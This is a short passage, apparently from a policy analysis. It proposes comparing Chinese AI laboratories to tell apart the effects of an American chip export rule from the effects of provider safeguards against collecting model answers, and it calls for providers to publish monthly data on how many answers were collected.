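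Comparing Chinese laboratories with one another would help to separate the effects of the chip rule and the safeguards. If the chip rule matters most, the next flagships from Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely more on data centres abroad, should fall further behind than those from Zhipu and DeepSeek. If the safeguards matter most, intermediate releases should show the effect first, especially at the laboratories that had collected the most answers and in the skills they had been trying to copy. CAISI and Epoch AI already publish many of the scores needed for this comparison, but American providers would also have to publish how much each Chinese laboratory still managed to collect each month.
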